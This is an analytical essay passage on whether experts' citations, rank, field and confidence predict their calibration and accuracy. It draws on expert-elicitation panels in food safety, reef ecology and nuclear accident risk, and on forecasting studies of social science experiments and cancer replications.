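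Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, scored the 72 experts on seed questions. Only four, or 6%, had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% in other elicitations. The researchers attribute this mainly to the procedure, in which interviewers who had never done this kind of elicitation questioned the experts remotely and in five languages. Some of the questions may also have been far from the experts' daily work. For one, they had to estimate the share of vegetables that was imported in the WHO subregion that relied most on imports.

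So a strong CV does not guarantee good calibration. The published analysis can't show whether a stronger CV would have brought better calibration. Everyone had passed the same selection, and Aspinall and colleagues report no comparison of scores with education, position or years of experience, although the organisers had collected all three.

Experts who gave more precise answers tended to be worse calibrated. The rank correlation between informativeness and calibration was −0.40, and a value that low would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 times. Part of this is unavoidable, since narrow intervals miss more often. The correlation came mostly from the worst-calibrated experts and was weaker among the better ones. An organiser who favours candidates for their precise, confident estimates therefore runs some risk of choosing poorly calibrated experts.

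When Aspinall and colleagues gave every expert equal weight, the panels' combined estimates were acceptably calibrated, and much better calibrated than those of individual members. They were also vaguer, with average informativeness falling from 1.56 for individuals to 0.51 for the panels. Weighting experts by their performance raised informativeness to 1.14 with only a small loss of calibration.

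Equal weighting did not have this effect in the reef study because Hemming and colleagues averaged the experts' lower and upper limits separately. A group's interval was therefore about as wide as a typical member's and contained the true value just as often, 69% of the time. The WHO analysts instead averaged whole probability distributions. If two experts give ranges that don't overlap, the average distribution covers both, so it is wider and more likely to contain the true value. An organiser who can't identify well-calibrated people can still get a well-calibrated panel, depending on how they average the answers.

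Discussion also seemed to improve calibration in the reef study. Of the 45 participants who changed their intervals afterward, 25 became better calibrated, typically by one question, and eight became worse. The median group score rose from 0.69 to 0.77. The study had no control group, so simply being asked to think again might have had the same effect.

A later American elicitation came closer to analysing experts' backgrounds. For *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways* (2021), Beshearse, Bruce and colleagues brought 48 experts together for two days in 2017, gave them two hours of instruction in probabilistic estimates and asked them 14 seed questions. They had searched publication records to find candidates but did not use those records to decide eligibility, because some qualified experts rarely publish.

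They then checked whether experts who worked mainly on food, mainly on water or on both formed separate schools of thought, and found no sign that they did. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of specialists. But they compared answers to the target questions, whose true values nobody knows, so the result doesn't show whether one background goes with better calibration than another.

### Short tests and willing volunteers

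All these studies scored people on few questions. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) used simulations in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* to find how many questions an analyst would need to confirm that one person is well calibrated. They simulated experts whose 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, and tested whether the results could show that the true rate was within five percentage points of that target. With a realistic 10 to 30 questions, the test had little power to confirm that even these ideal experts were well calibrated. It outperformed a simple check of whether the hit rate was exactly 90% only with about 80 questions or more.

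Dharmarathne and colleagues also applied the test to three of the reef participants, whose 80% intervals had captured 69%, 75% and 77% of the true values. The test could not confirm that any of them was well calibrated, although 77% is as close to 80% as possible with 13 questions. A poorly calibrated person can also appear well calibrated, since someone whose 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time would still have about a 17% chance of capturing at least 10 of 13 true values.

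Comparisons between groups are less vulnerable to this problem because individual luck partly averages out. The 40 men on the reef together gave about 500 intervals, and the women almost as many, so the study could detect a difference between men and women even though it could not reliably classify any individual. But everyone answered the same 13 questions, so adding participants would not show whether the difference holds for other questions or in another year.

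The participants were also volunteers. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round. The 18 who withdrew after that round had performed as well as those who stayed, but there are no scores for the people who never started. Participants made 122 recommendations of experts, some of which may have named the same person, and only 13 of the people they named took part. If the most eminent reef scientists mostly did not take part, reputations varied less among the participants than in the field as a whole, which would make any effect of reputation on calibration harder to detect.

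## Citation counts and calibration in nuclear safety panels

Citations are a convenient marker of status because an organiser can count them without bringing people together to rate their colleagues. In 2008, Cooke and colleagues tested whether citation counts could replace seed questions, which take much more work to prepare. They scored the calibration and informativeness of experts' intervals, but did not compare citations with the accuracy of best guesses.

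The data came from a study that the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran jointly in the 1990s. Panels of internationally known experts estimated how radioactive material from a nuclear accident would spread through the air, settle on the ground, enter crops and livestock, and harm people. Seven panels had usable seed questions, between 8 and 55 each. Another panel's seed questions were unusable because they depended on new data about the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which analysts were still working through. The two panels on wet and dry deposition (how material settles with and without rain) appear to have been the same eight people answering two sets of questions.

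### Turning citations into weights

An expert's weight depended on how many papers by the other panel members cited that expert. A paper that cited several of the expert's works counted once, but a paper by two other panel members counted twice. Self-citations did not count, which mattered a lot because most experts had cited themselves more often than the rest of the panel had cited them.

On the atmospheric dispersion panel, the eight experts had 62 such citations between them. One expert had 40, so their weight was 40/62 = 0.645, compared with 0.125 under equal weighting. Three others had no citations, so their answers had no influence on the citation-weighted estimate.

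Counting only citations from within the panel largely avoided confusion between scientists who share a name. But it also means the weights measure standing among a handful of colleagues, which may differ from standing in the whole field. An eminent scientist from a neighbouring speciality could easily get a weight near zero.

### Citation weights against equal and performance weights

The researchers pooled each panel's probability distributions in three ways, using citation weights, equal weights and performance weights. An expert's performance weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pool the best score. The table shows each pool's calibration score.

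| Panel | People | Seed questions | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 7 | 15 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Internal dosimetry (doses inside the body) | 6 | 55 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | 31 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.000004 |
| Farm animals | 7 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
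| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.66 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 8 | 23 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

(Another table in the paper lists only 5 seed questions for wet deposition. That must be a mistake, because one expert's score there is lower than anyone could get with five questions.)

Citation weights produced a pool with a calibration score above 0.05 in five of the seven panels, compared with four for equal weights and six for performance weights. Cooke and colleagues write that citation weights beat equal weights on four panels, but the combined scores in their table (calibration times informativeness) put the number at five. They may have left out the soil and plant panel, where all three pools failed badly and citation weights were ahead by a trivial amount. On calibration alone, citation weights beat equal weights on three panels, lost on two and tied on two.

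The two ties became wins on the combined score because the citation-weighted pools were more informative, as they were in six of the seven panels. But this is weak evidence for weighting by citations. A pool that relies mostly on two or three people covers fewer differing opinions, so it tends to be narrower however those people were chosen. Arbitrary lopsided weights might have won some of these comparisons too.

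The better calibration of the citation-weighted pools is also less impressive given who received the weight. In the dry deposition panel, the most cited expert received 41% of the weight and was by far the best calibrated, with a score of 0.53 when nobody else scored above 0.003, but also gave the vaguest answers. In the wet deposition panel, the most cited expert had a calibration score of about one in a million, and the best-calibrated expert had no citations. The citation-weighted pool still did much better than the equally weighted one.

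Members' errors can offset each other in a pool, as in the WHO panels on contaminated food, so a good score for a citation-weighted pool is not evidence that the highly cited members were well calibrated.

Citation weights did the most harm in the early health effects panel. All seven experts had calibration scores below 0.0004, yet weighting them equally produced a pool with an acceptable score of 0.09. Citation weights gave three of the experts 87% of the total weight, and the pool's score fell to 0.002.

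### Performance weights had a head start

The analysts scored performance weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, which gave those weights an advantage in the table. The gap between performance weights and citation weights is therefore probably too large. The comparison between citation weights and equal weights is fair, because neither uses the answers to the seed questions.

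Cooke (2008) reported a fairer test in *Response to discussants*, using 13 studies with many seed questions. Cooke split each study's questions into two halves, set the performance weights on one half and scored the pooled judgments on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 20 of the 26 runs. Four of the 13 studies appear to be panels from the nuclear accident study, and performance weights won six of their eight runs. Both losses were in wet deposition, and in one of them performance weights had a calibration score of 0.0001, against 0.11 for equal weights.

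Larger tests have since shown that the advantage of performance weights comes from informativeness rather than calibration. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights on 80% of the seed questions in 33 newer studies and scored the pools on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 studies. Their pools were about twice as informative but somewhat worse calibrated. In the later analysis of 49 panels by Cooke and colleagues, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 panels, despite an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights.

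As in the WHO panels, performance weights mainly narrow the ranges, and calibration gets slightly worse. Citation weights need no seed questions, so they would be useful if they had the same effect, but they failed in the early health panel, where equal weights gave an acceptable result.

### Were the most cited experts better calibrated?

The pooled results don't show whether experts with more citations tend to be better calibrated, which is the question that matters most for choosing experts. Cooke and colleagues plotted citation ranks against ranks on the combined score but gave no correlation coefficients. Their appendix lists every expert's citation weight and scores, so the coefficients can be calculated here.

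A rank correlation is suitable because calibration scores within a panel can differ by a factor of a million or more, so an ordinary correlation would depend almost entirely on one or two people. The example below is atmospheric dispersion. The citation counts are the published weights multiplied by 62, and rank 1 is the highest. People with the same count share the average of the ranks they occupy.

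| Expert | Citations | Calibration score | Citation rank | Calibration rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0.136 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 18 | 0.022 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.034 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.009 | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.014 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0015 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00000008 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |

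The squared differences add up to 4.5. Spearman's formula for the rank correlation among n people is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which gives 1 − 27/504 = 0.95. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

The formula is slightly inaccurate when people share ranks, so the next table uses the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, which allows for ties. The 0.95 is the same either way. One dry deposition expert has a published weight of 0.001, which is less than a single citation would give, and counts as uncited here.

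| Panel | People | Citations and calibration score | Citations and combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Farm animals | 7 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Early health effects | 7 | 0.14 | −0.23 |
| Internal dosimetry | 6 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.20 |

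The average correlation between citation counts and calibration is 0.26, which would be a modest link in the direction organisers hope for. But if citations had nothing to do with calibration, panels of these sizes would still produce an average at least this far from zero about 12% of the time. The average also depends heavily on the atmospheric dispersion panel, and falls to 0.14 without it.

The dispersion result is hard to dismiss as luck. Matching citation counts to calibration scores at random would make the rankings agree this closely only about once in 1,100 tries, so chance would be unlikely to produce such a result even once in seven panels. Citations may reflect relevant skill in some specialities and not in others, but the study doesn't explain why they would in dispersion, so an organiser couldn't have known this in advance.

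Using the combined score changes little in most panels, because that score depends mostly on calibration. The exception is the early health panel, where the correlation changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. The most cited expert there gave the vaguest answers and the uncited expert gave the most precise ones, but their calibration scores were almost the same (0.00032 and 0.00028). Neither correlation means much, because all the experts in that panel were very badly calibrated.

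Cooke and colleagues describe the ranks as agreeing well in the dispersion and farm animals panels, running in opposite directions in early health, and showing no clear pattern elsewhere. They left out soil and plants. According to the figures in their appendix, the reversal is stronger in wet deposition than in early health.

Related seed questions matter less here than for the scores themselves, because the correlations use only the experts' ranking. In Calleo's simulations, a calibration score that was too harsh on everyone still gave the least weight to the worst experts if they were clearly worse than the others. Missing answers may be a bigger problem. On the internal dosimetry panel, one expert answered 28 of the 55 seed questions and another answered all of them, so their scores are not fully comparable.

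### Finding the few who were well calibrated

An average correlation may understate how useful citations could be to an organiser who mainly wants to find one or two well-calibrated people. Well-calibrated experts were rare in these panels. Only 6 of the 47 individual scores in the appendix (13%) are above 0.05, compared with about a quarter in the newer studies.

Five of those six scores belong to the most cited or second most cited person on a panel. The top two places account for 14 of the 47 scores, so 36% of the highly cited experts passed the 0.05 threshold, against 3% of everyone else. If citations were irrelevant, a result this favourable to highly cited experts would occur about three times in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence, because there was no reason to compare the top two with the rest before seeing the data. Still, this is better evidence that citations predict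 calibration than the average correlation is.

Citation counts are not a safe guide to calibration, because nine of the 14 highly cited experts scored below the threshold, some of them far below. On the internal dosimetry panel, the most cited expert had the worst calibration score of the six, at less than one in a trillion, while the second most cited had the best, at 0.73. The two had nearly the same number of citations (about 50 and 45 of the panel's 180), so citation counts would not have helped anyone choose between them.

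### Dropping uncited experts before the elicitation

Even if citations are a poor way to weight experts, organisers might use them to decide whom to invite. Cooke and colleagues simulated this by removing every expert without citations from four panels and recalculating the pools. The citation-weighted pools did not change, because those experts already had zero weight.

| Panel | Experts removed | Equal weights, before and after | Performance weights, before and after |
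|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 1 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.39 → 0.02 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 3 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Dry deposition | 3 | 0.002 → 0.002 | 0.66 → 0.66 |
| Wet deposition | 3 | 0.003 → 0.05 | 0.26 → 0.17 |

In the early health panel, excluding one uncited expert turned two acceptable pools into poor ones. That expert had the third-best calibration score of the seven and the best combined score. The researchers say that selecting experts by citations in such a case is potentially very dangerous, and conclude that their data do not support using citations to nominate experts.

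One bad case out of four is weak evidence for how often this would happen. But removing uncited people never improved a performance-weighted pool, and it improved an equally weighted one only in wet deposition. An organiser who screened by citations would therefore have gained little in these panels and risked a serious loss.

The changes also had little to do with how well calibrated the removed people were. The three uncited dispersion experts had the worst calibration scores on their panel, yet the equally weighted pool scored slightly lower without them. On the wet deposition panel, the uncited experts included the best-calibrated member, yet the equally weighted pool improved without them. Experts whom the others rarely cite may come from different schools of thought. Their estimates would then widen the pool, which helps if the rest share the same mistake and hurts otherwise.

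The test covers only people who had already passed the organisers' selection. It can't show what would have happened if the organisers had invited less prominent scientists. Panel citations also don't exist until there is a panel, so an organiser choosing experts would have to use some broader count.

### What the panels can and cannot settle

The panels are very small. With eight people, a rank correlation must be about 0.74 or more to be significant at the 5% level, and with four people even a perfect match between two rankings has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring at random. Only the dispersion panel produced a significant correlation. The experts were also all eminent, so their status varied less, which makes a correlation with calibration harder to detect.

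Citation counts favour older scientists, who have had more time to publish and be cited. Cooke and colleagues considered counting only recent citations, but any cutoff year would be arbitrary and might decide the result. Giving older citations less weight would require a similarly arbitrary choice of weights. If calibration does not improve with age, total citations will predict it less well across a panel of mixed ages than among people at the same career stage. The appendix gives no ages, so nobody can check this from the published figures.

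Counting citations from the whole scientific literature would be closer to what organisers normally mean by a strong publication record. Replying to suggestions from the statistician Simon French, Cooke accepted that citation weights were harder to put into practice than they first appeared, and cautioned that counting all citations would take much more work. The extra work is probably less of an obstacle now that databases keep a profile for each author. A bigger obstacle is that the study published the experts' names but did not link them to their answers, so an outsider cannot repeat the analysis with total citations, years of experience or academic rank.

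No later study seems to have tested citation weights, although Cooke's view has become firmer. The 2008 paper calls the results mixed and encourages further research. In a later article for the magazine Resources, Cooke wrote that "good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons". The article summarises the analysis of 49 panels, which does not compare experts' scores with citations. Cooke's statement is too strong for the 2008 data, in which the correlation is weak on average and varies so much between panels that it could be anything from zero to moderate.

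Researchers have since looked for other weights that need no seed questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) weighted people by their prior knowledge and by signs of how they approached the task, such as the quality of their reasoning, engagement and willingness to change their minds. On three datasets, most of these methods were very similar in accuracy, calibration and informativeness, and most did better than the plain average or median. An organiser can observe much of the information used for these weights during an elicitation, without knowing a participant's reputation.

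## Researchers' forecasts of experiments and replications

Studies of researchers' forecasts avoid two weaknesses of the nuclear safety panels, which were small and did not link experts' scores to their CVs. Researchers describe a study to their colleagues before its results are public and ask them to predict what it found. The answers become known fairly soon, hundreds of people can take part online, and anyone can look up a participant's rank, field and citations. But most of these forecasting studies ask only for a best guess, so they mainly measure accuracy, not calibration.

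### Fifteen versions of a button-pressing task

The most detailed test of academic status comes from DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*. In May 2015 they paid nearly 10,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each a-b pair earned a point. They randomly assigned the workers to 18 groups, whose instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. Some groups could earn a few cents per 100 points. Others could earn a donation to the Red Cross, a lottery prize or a bonus paid two weeks later. One group got no bonus but read that many earlier participants had scored more than 2,000 points.

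Forecasters learned the average score in three of the groups: 1,521 points with no performance pay, 2,029 with 1 cent per 100 points and 2,175 with 10 cents. They predicted the average in the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at those 15 results until the academics had answered, so the results could not leak. Five randomly chosen respondents would receive $1,000 minus an amount that grew with their squared errors, so everyone had a reason to give their best guess.

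DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists, mostly from the programmes of a few conferences. At least one of the two had some connection to each person invited. All 15 forecasts were completed by 208 of them. Of those 208, 45% were full professors and 36% were assistant professors. DellaVigna and Pope also surveyed 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 Mechanical Turk workers who had not been in the original experiment.

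The 15 true averages ranged from 1,602 to 2,188 points. The academics' forecasts were off by 169 points on average. Someone who knew only the plausible range and guessed at random between 1,500 and 2,200 would have been off by 225, so the academics' average error was only a quarter smaller.

### Rank, citations and field

DellaVigna and Pope used regressions to compare the errors that different groups of people made on the same treatments. The estimates in the table come from their more detailed working paper, DellaVigna and Pope (2016), and the intervals are calculated from its standard errors. A positive estimate means that the group named first made larger errors.

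| Comparison | Difference in average error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full professors and assistant professors | 16 | −1 to 33 |
| Associate professors and assistant professors | 24 | 1 to 46 |
| PhD students and assistant professors | 8 | −8 to 25 |
| People with ten times as many citations as others | 10 | 1 to 19 |
| Psychologists and behavioural economists | 23 | 0 to 45 |
| Authors of a paper on the treatment's topic and everyone else | 9 | −8 to 25 |
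| People who had used Mechanical Turk in research and those who hadn't | 6 | −10 to 22 |

None of these markers went with smaller errors. Experience with the setting didn't help, although half of the academics had run studies with the same kind of online worker. Nor did having published on the topic. For that comparison the researchers looked at whether a person did better on the treatments they had written about than on the others, which removes any difference in general ability. The result rules out a benefit of more than about 8 points, or 5% of the average error. (They also looked at people who had written a highly influential paper on the topic, but there were too few to give a useful estimate.)

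Full professors and highly cited people made slightly less accurate forecasts. The journal article concludes only that citations and rank do not correlate with accuracy. That is the safer reading, because the effect is small, the researchers tested many markers, and none of rank, citations and field is significant when all three enter the same regression. Senior people also have more citations, so it is hard to separate the effect of rank from that of citations.

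The citation estimate converts to a correlation of roughly 0.16 between the logarithm of citations and error (95% interval 0.02 to 0.29), so more-cited economists tended to make larger errors. In Burgman and colleagues' six earlier workshops, people with higher peer ratings tended to make smaller errors, with a pooled correlation of −0.19. The two results probably don't conflict, since peer ratings and citations measure different things and the workshop participants answered factual questions about their own fields. But this larger sample shows no sign of a similar advantage for high-status economists.

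DellaVigna and Pope checked whether prominent academics had rushed because they were busy. Those with high rank or many citations did not seem to finish faster or read less carefully. Academics who took longer were not more accurate. Those who took more than 25 minutes had errors 24 points larger than those who took five to ten, though some of the slower group had probably left the page open.

A narrow range of status is a less convincing explanation here than for the nuclear panels. The invitees who took part were somewhat less senior than those who didn't, but they ranged from new assistant professors to some of the most cited people in the field. The PhD students widened the range further, and their average error was 171 points, almost the same as the academics' 169.

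DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics how many of the 15 forecasts various groups would get right, meaning within 100 points of the truth. The academics expected the 15 most cited participants to do better than average and PhD students to do worse. But the PhD students did as well as the academics, and the most cited participants did, if anything, slightly worse. So the social expectation hypothesis describes what these academics believed about each other fairly well, but not how they performed.

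The task limits how far the result extends. In an intermediate version of the paper, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) note that pressing keys is artificial and that experts could have an advantage where institutional detail matters, as in health insurance. Their forecasters also spent only minutes on the questions. An expert on a risk panel may have two days and a stack of papers, and knowledge that doesn't help with a quick guess could matter more there.

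### Academics compared with students and online workers

Even if an academic's rank makes no difference, being an academic might. Whether it did depends on how one measures accuracy.

| Group | Average individual error | Error of the group's average forecast | Individual rank correlation | Rank correlation of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
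| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The academics were no better than undergraduates or online workers at ordering the 15 treatments from least to most effective, as measured by rank correlation. But their forecasts had smaller errors than the undergraduates' and much smaller errors than the online workers'.

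The two measures give different results because many non-experts misjudged the overall level. A quarter of the online workers underestimated the average score across the treatments by at least 200 points, while almost no academic made an error that large. Someone who makes this error can still have a good idea of which incentives work best. An online sample may therefore serve as well as a professor if a policymaker only wants to know which of several letters will get the most replies. A panel that has to estimate the size of a risk needs to get the level right, and the academics were better at predicting the level.

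The ranking result deserves a little less trust than the others because DellaVigna and Pope added the rank correlation after colleagues suggested it at seminars. The three measures of accuracy they had registered in advance were all based on the size of the errors.

Averaging forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing forecasters by any marker. The academics' average forecast was off by 93 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. On a typical treatment, 37% of academics came closer than the average forecast, but they were different people each time. Most of the gain came from averaging the first few forecasts. The average forecast of five randomly chosen academics was off by 114 points, and that of 20 by 99.

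### The newest test, with German professors

Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, used data from 2020 to compare how well 127 economics professors in Germany and a representative sample of the public predicted the results of an experiment. In the experiment, about 3,100 German adults said whether public spending on schools should rise. One group answered with no further information, a second first learned that spending was €7,300 per pupil per year, and a third could click to see that figure. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would want higher spending.

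| Group in the experiment | Actual share | Professors' average forecast | Public's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Given the spending figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look up the figure | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors' accuracy did not vary noticeably with their field or with how certain they said they were. Specialists in the economics of education gave almost the same forecasts as experimental economists, microeconomists and macroeconomists.

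The newest large test confirms the 2018 result on field. It does not retest the results on citations and rank, because Grewenig and colleagues did not compare those traits, and most participants were established professors in any case, with an average age of 53 across the sample. On its own, the result for education specialists is weaker than it looks, because only about 8% of the professors, around ten people, had published in that field.

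The new results on ranking run opposite to DellaVigna and Pope's. The professors correctly expected that giving people the figure would reduce support more than letting them look it up. The public expected almost the same effect from both, with a one-point difference in the wrong direction. This is rather weak evidence that laypeople can't rank treatments, because there were only two effects to rank and the public's forecasts for them were nearly equal. DellaVigna and Pope's study is a better test because it had fifteen treatments.

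The professors' advantage in predicting levels was much larger than the academics' advantage over undergraduates in the button-pressing study. One likely reason is that DellaVigna and Pope told everyone three of the results, so even people with no intuition for the task had a starting point. Grewenig and colleagues tried this with about 1,000 members of the public, telling them that 78% had favoured higher spending in a similar survey the year before, which was almost the right answer. This raised the average forecast for the group without information only from 47% to 53%.

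Some of the gap may come from how people reason. When asked to explain their answers, 57% of the public described a gut feeling. Of the professors who replied, 48% described working the answer out and 27% drew on knowledge. Members of the public who reasoned in a structured way were more accurate than the rest of the public, but less accurate than the professors. Members of the public who said they knew related studies were less accurate than those who didn't, so self-rated expertise may be a poor guide to accuracy, at least among people without the training to use what they have read.

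The professors were also wrong in the same direction in all three groups, by 10 to 19 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts could not have removed this shared error, and choosing different professors would not have helped much.

### Sixty-six studies instead of one

Each of these experiments relies on a single study, which might happen to suit or mislead a particular kind of expert. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) address this in *Forecasting Social Science* by analysing the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies for others to predict. The projects range from cash transfers in Chicago to teacher training in El Salvador. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects.

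Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field did not increase accuracy. This evidence is considerably better than that from either single experiment because it covers many topics and research teams. It also makes it hard to attribute the earlier null result to the unusual task. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, so specialists may know more about an intervention but be no less optimistic about it.

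The platform's users choose which surveys to answer, which could hide an effect of field. If outsiders mostly answer when they think they understand a study, those in the data will forecast better than outsiders in general. The comparison is still relevant to expert panels, though, because their organisers also choose among people who have agreed to take part.

### Did the forecasters know how accurate they were?

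DellaVigna and Pope's data include one rough measure of calibration. Each person estimated how many of their 15 forecasts would be within 100 points of the truth. The academics expected about six to be that close, and about six were. As a group, they were neither overconfident nor underconfident, unlike the experts in most elicitation studies.

But academics who expected to do well were no more likely to be right. If people's expectations had matched their results, each additional forecast that someone expected to get right would have raised their chance of success on each of the 15 by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points. DellaVigna and Pope estimated the actual increase with a regression that controlled for rank, field and time spent. It was 0.1 points for academics (95% interval roughly −0.7 to 0.9), 0.7 for students and 0.9 for online workers. The increases for students and online workers were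 statistically significant, but only about a tenth of what good calibration would require.

The academics apparently knew how hard the task was for people like them, but their confidence in their own answers was almost no help in identifying who would be more accurate. The researchers did not compare this kind of calibration across ranks or citation counts, so the study leaves open whether senior academics judged their own accuracy better than junior ones.

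In other studies, confidence was a similar or worse guide to accuracy. Among the German professors, those who felt certain predicted 65% support in the group without information, and those who felt uncertain predicted 64%. Among the public, however, people who were more certain came closer to the truth. Across the platform's 66 projects, DellaVigna and Vivalt found that confident forecasters were less accurate than others. Confidence is therefore a poor reason to choose someone for a panel, and it may be a reason for caution.

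### What earlier answers revealed

Forecasters' accuracy on a single treatment predicted their accuracy on the others better than anything on a CV did. This treatment, one of 15, paid 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters could estimate its result well from the three results they had seen. Academics whose forecast for it was 100 points closer to the truth were also about 9.5 points closer on the other 14, after allowing for rank, field, confidence and time spent. The figure was 24 points for students and 31 for online workers. Accuracy on almost any other group of treatments could be used in the same way.

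Academics' errors on one question only weakly predict their errors on another, with a correlation of about 0.09. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on other questions, along with all their other information about the academics, to pick the 20% who should have been most accurate, but that group did no better than the rest.

A longer test would do much more. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how a test improves with length, gives the expected correlation between a person's scores on two tests of k questions each when single questions correlate at r:

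kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.09 and k = 15, this is 1.35/2.26, or about 0.60. One question is nearly useless for choosing among academics, but 15 would separate the better forecasters from the worse fairly well. None of the markers in the table above separates them nearly as well.

Part of this consistency could be specific to the task, because someone who misjudges the overall level will be wrong on every treatment in the same experiment. But DellaVigna and Vivalt found a substantial correlation in people's accuracy across different studies in the platform data, which removes much of this concern. They also show how to give more weight to forecasters with a record of high accuracy. These results are about best guesses, not calibration.

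Selecting forecasters by their earlier answers worked best among non-experts, because they differed more from each other. The best 20% of students, chosen partly by their answers to the 4-cent question, were individually about 15% more accurate than the academics. Their average forecast was off by 73 points, compared with 95 for the academics' average in the same analysis. The best 20% of online workers were individually nearly as accurate as the academics, and their average forecast was also off by 73 points.

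### Cancer replications

Forecasts of replications are given as probabilities, which makes calibration easier to examine. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, surveyed 138 experts on the first six mouse experiments in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat well-known studies. For each experiment, the experts gave the probability that the replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large.

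Five of the six replications had reported results by the time of the analysis, and none succeeded on either significance or effect size. The experts had given an average probability of success of 75% for significance and 50% for effect size. If each replication had independently had a 75% chance of a significant result, the chance of all five failing would have been about 1 in 1,000.

Benjamin and colleagues used the form of the Brier score in which always saying 50% earns 0.25. The experts did much worse than that when forecasting significance, with mean scores of 0.61 for studies in their own area and 0.52 for the others. A study counted as being in an expert's own area if the researchers had found that expert through papers that cited the original study or closely resembled it.

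Specialists scored 0.09 worse on calibration in their own area, but the difference could be due to chance, as its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15. The two scores on effect size were almost equal, at 0.27 and 0.25. The specialists were clearly more optimistic about their own area, where they gave a probability of at least 75% in 63% of their forecasts, compared with 51% elsewhere.

### Was a strong publication record a help?

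Experts with a higher h-index made more accurate forecasts. (An h-index of 20 means that a person has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) They tended to give lower probabilities, and lower probabilities were more accurate. The correlation between h-index and the stated probability was −0.18 for significance and −0.15 for effect size. On effect size, the experts with the highest h-indices had a mean Brier score of 0.17, which is better than they would have scored by always answering 50%.

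This is the clearest result in favour of publication record among the forecasting studies, but it is weak evidence that a strong record goes with good calibration. When every outcome is a failure, the Brier score is the average of the squared probabilities. Its uncertainty and discrimination components are both zero, so the whole score is miscalibration. A person who gave every study a 10% chance without reading any of the papers would have scored 0.01 and looked almost perfectly calibrated. The same forecasts would look very poorly calibrated on a set of studies that mostly replicated.

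All five outcomes in the cancer study were negative, so any more pessimistic group would have scored better. The results therefore can't distinguish experts who judge evidence well from those who are pessimistic about everything. Female experts there gave probabilities about 8% higher than male experts and so had worse Brier scores, whereas in Hemming and colleagues' reef study women were much better calibrated than men. Senior researchers in the field are also mostly men, so part of the advantage of a high h-index may reflect whatever made the men more pessimistic.

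The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. Benjamin and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for these correlations, but they had h-indexes for only 130 experts. With 130 independent observations, a correlation of −0.18 has a p-value of about 0.04, and a correlation of −0.15 has one of about 0.09. The researchers must have counted each forecast separately, although forecasts by the same person tend to be similar.

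Only about 6% of the invited experts took part, and their average h-index was 26, compared with 32 for a sample of those who didn't. Critics also argued that the replication teams had not reproduced the original methods well enough, which casts some doubt on what the outcomes mean. This matters less for a test of forecasters, because they knew the replication plans and could have allowed for such difficulties.

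Experts who were more confident in their forecasts again had worse Brier scores on significance. The correlation was 0.36, twice the size of the correlation between the h-index and the forecasts.

### Experienced researchers and trainees

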